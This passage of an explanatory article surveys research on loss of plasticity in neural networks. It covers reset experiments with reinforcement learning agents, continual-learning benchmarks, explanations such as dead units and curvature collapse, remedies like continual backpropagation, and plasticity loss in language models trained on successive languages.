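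In one experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to normal training with one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. They then gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with the same settings but new random weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough to learn from, so the problem was in the first agent's networks.

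Their remedy is to reset the last few layers of the agent's networks to random values at regular intervals, or the whole of a small network, and to keep the replay buffer. This is the reverse of a window, which discards old data and leaves the weights in place. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse. The table shows scores averaged over the middle half of the results, with 95 percent intervals:

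| Agent and test | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Resets helped most when agents trained most heavily on each data point. For SAC, they more than doubled the score at 32 updates per step. They brought no major benefit where early training had done no harm, as in one running task. Each reset also temporarily lowers performance, which would add to a clinic's regret.

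An agent can damage its own learning even in a fixed environment, because its data change as its behavior changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents also lose the ability to learn good strategies when they cycle through a series of Atari games.

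### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

These experiments differ in what changes during training:

| Experiment | Inputs | Outcome for a given input |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start on random halves | Same distribution | Same |
| Slowly-Changing Regression | Change gradually | Same |
| Permuted MNIST | Almost no overlap between tasks | Same |
| CIFAR-100 with added classes | New kinds of image join the old | Same |
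| Random labels | Same images | New label in every task |
| Continual ImageNet | New pair of classes in every task | The two outputs stand for new classes |
| Ant on a changing floor | Change with the ant's movement | Same action has a different effect |

Slowly-Changing Regression, also by Dohare and colleagues, is the clearest case of covariate shift. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. Some of the digits stay fixed for long stretches, and from time to time one of them flips. A fixed network with 100 hidden units computes the true outcome. The learner has only five hidden units, too few to match that network, so its best weights depend on the current inputs and it has to adjust after each flip. The flips are random, so there is no obvious reason for later inputs to be harder. The learner's error nevertheless rose after a good start with all six activation functions tested. With two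 of the most common ones, it rose to the level of a linear model.

In Permuted MNIST, each task rearranges the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits in a new way. The old data remain correct but do not cover the new inputs, so the transfer exponent is infinite. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) used a standard mathematical approximation of very wide networks to show that the rearrangement itself does not make learning harder. They conclude that a gradual change in the network caused the decline.

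Randomly relabeling images is an extreme form of concept drift, in which the images stay the same but their labels change. Lyle and colleagues varied how many labels changed at once while keeping the total amount of relabeling the same. Changing 1 percent of the labels at a time hardly interfered with learning, changing 10 percent did much more damage, and larger changes did more still.

### Inactive units, large weights and flat directions

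Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns this result unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. If the result is negative for every record, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Researchers call such a unit dead. In Permuted MNIST, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

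Dohare and colleagues also found that as a network loses plasticity, its weights keep growing, which tends to slow gradient descent, and its units become more alike, which leaves it fewer distinct features to build on.

None of these changes explains every case. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained 128 agents on simple tasks and measured how well each could learn something new. Weight size, the number of inactive units and feature diversity each correlated positively with this ability on some tasks and negatively on others. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, compared activation functions on repeatedly relabeled digits. A network with leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through when a unit's summed input is negative, lost plasticity even though its weight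 updates kept getting larger. A tanh network kept its plasticity on the same task while its features became less diverse. A penalty that kept the features diverse did not prevent the loss of plasticity.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a loss of curvature instead. How sharply the error curves depends on the direction in which the weights move. Under gradient descent with step size η on a simplified network, each step multiplies the part of the error that belongs to a direction with curvature c by

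1 − η · c.

At learning rate η, a thousand steps of gradient descent remove nearly all of the error along a direction of curvature c if η · c is 0.01, but only about 10 percent if it is 0.0001. A network with few curved directions can therefore correct only a few kinds of error in a limited number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues count the directions that make up 99 percent of the total curvature at the start of a new task. In tests on digits, small photographs and ImageNet, this count fell whenever plasticity did.

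Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern on Continual ImageNet. At task 50 the network still had many curved directions, and by task 300 it had only a few. Methods designed to prevent dead units or large weights also prevented this collapse. That fits the idea that loss of curvature is the common factor, but it could also be a result of other damage, since these comparisons do not change curvature alone.

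Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, came closer to a test of cause and effect. They changed only one layer's activation function slopes, which determine how strongly errors adjust the weights. The change did not immediately alter the network's weights or predictions. Giving a worn-out network the slopes from early in its training raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points, depending on the setting. Giving an early network the worn-out slopes lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. The direction of the effect was the same in all ten repetitions of every comparison.

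They also describe how units lose their slopes. After a task, the network is confident in its answers. When the labels change, those answers are wrong, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to lower the outputs of the active units, which lowers the sums in those units. With ReLU, the average push is proportional to the unit's output times its slope, which is never negative, so it can only push the unit down. The push acts through the average input and the bias. On random labels, blocking both routes kept accuracy at 99 percent over tasks 181 to 200, compared with 63 percent when the bias route stayed open.

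This account is less complete for other kinds of change. On a sequence with real labels, the network with both routes blocked did 6 to 12 points worse than an unmodified one on most tasks. On Permuted MNIST, where only the inputs change, the same approach removed about 70 to 80 percent of the loss. Most modern networks have normalization layers, but the main tests used networks without them.

The optimizer can add to the damage. Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the average of squares adapts a hundred times more slowly, so if a sudden change makes the gradients 100 times larger, the updates are about 6.5 times their normal size after ten steps. The 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues found that such updates can kill most of a network's units, and that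 changing two of Adam's settings prevented this.

A network can also lose plasticity without any change in its data. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict numbers with a large average. The larger the average, the less well the networks later learned to predict new numbers.

### Keeping a network able to learn

Random starting weights are easy to train, so several remedies keep the weights close to their starting values. One penalizes the distance between each weight and its starting value. Lewandowski and colleagues penalize only the difference between the overall distributions of starting and current weights, so individual weights can move further. Suppose three weights start at −1, 0 and 1 and end at 1, −1 and 0. The first penalty, using squared distances, is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, but the second is zero because the set of values is the same. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep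 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes weight clipping, which limits each weight to a fixed range around zero without pulling it toward any particular value.

Continual backpropagation, by Dohare and colleagues, replaces individual units. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, and periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already computes. It also protects the new unit from replacement for a while. In a layer of 512 units, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object, where shrink and perturb only reduced it.

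Results for normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, are mixed. On Permuted MNIST, one form of it improved accuracy at first but then made accuracy decline more steeply than with no remedy. Lyle and colleagues found that another form, layer normalization, together with a small penalty on large weights, worked best of the combinations they tried. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different methods and different sequence lengths (800 tasks and 20 tasks).

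Lyle and colleagues also tested their combination of layer normalization and the penalty on a natural shift, training networks on wildlife photographs from 20 camera locations in turn. Networks with both had lower error on later locations than networks without them, and the gap widened as training went on. On an artificial sequence of 20 tasks, accuracy tended to improve from one task to the next, so earlier training was helping.

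### When earlier training helps

Earlier training often helps, particularly when new data are scarce. Ash and Adams trained a network on one image collection and then on part of another. This warm start usually did better than a fresh network when the second dataset was small, but the fresh network often did better once the dataset was large enough. When the two collections were very different, the fresh network sometimes did better at every size. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the warm start and the fresh network, so a developer wouldn't have to predict which to use.

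A clinic with 50 records from a new nursing home would probably benefit from starting with its old network, while one with 50,000 might do better to train a new one from scratch. Under covariate shift, training from scratch means using the old and new records together.

### Language models

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether such models lose plasticity too. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its error fell.

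Training on other languages first helped and later hurt. The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese less well right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5 percent before its decline began. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer for each language, so outdated optimizer averages can't explain the decline. They estimate that it begins after

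T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters delay the decline by a factor of only about 6.7. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion.

These forecasts go far beyond the largest model tested, but they agree with an earlier study. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) examined fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' summary, models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had exceeded 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts the most harm when the new task differs most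 from the original training.

Neither result requires a shift during the original training. Springer and colleagues' models trained on a fixed mixture of text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, and these lost plasticity too, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer. The cause of this loss is unclear. Large weights, inactive units and unusual attention patterns became more common in some models, but none tracked the decline consistently. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that in a small language model, the remedies that worked were those acting on the parts shared by all tasks, which their explanation does not cover.

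Even a language model that has lost plasticity can be a better starting point than a random one. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way of reinitializing networks, trained language models in two phases. Extending the first phase further past its best point reduced the old model's advantage over a fully reset one but did not eliminate it. The knowledge lost in a full reset hurt performance more than the recovered plasticity helped. Full resets worked much better in the paper's image tests.

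These three studies vary the language of the text, the length of training or the starting weights, but not the age of the text, so they don't settle whether a model trained first on older text learns newer text less well than one trained on both together.
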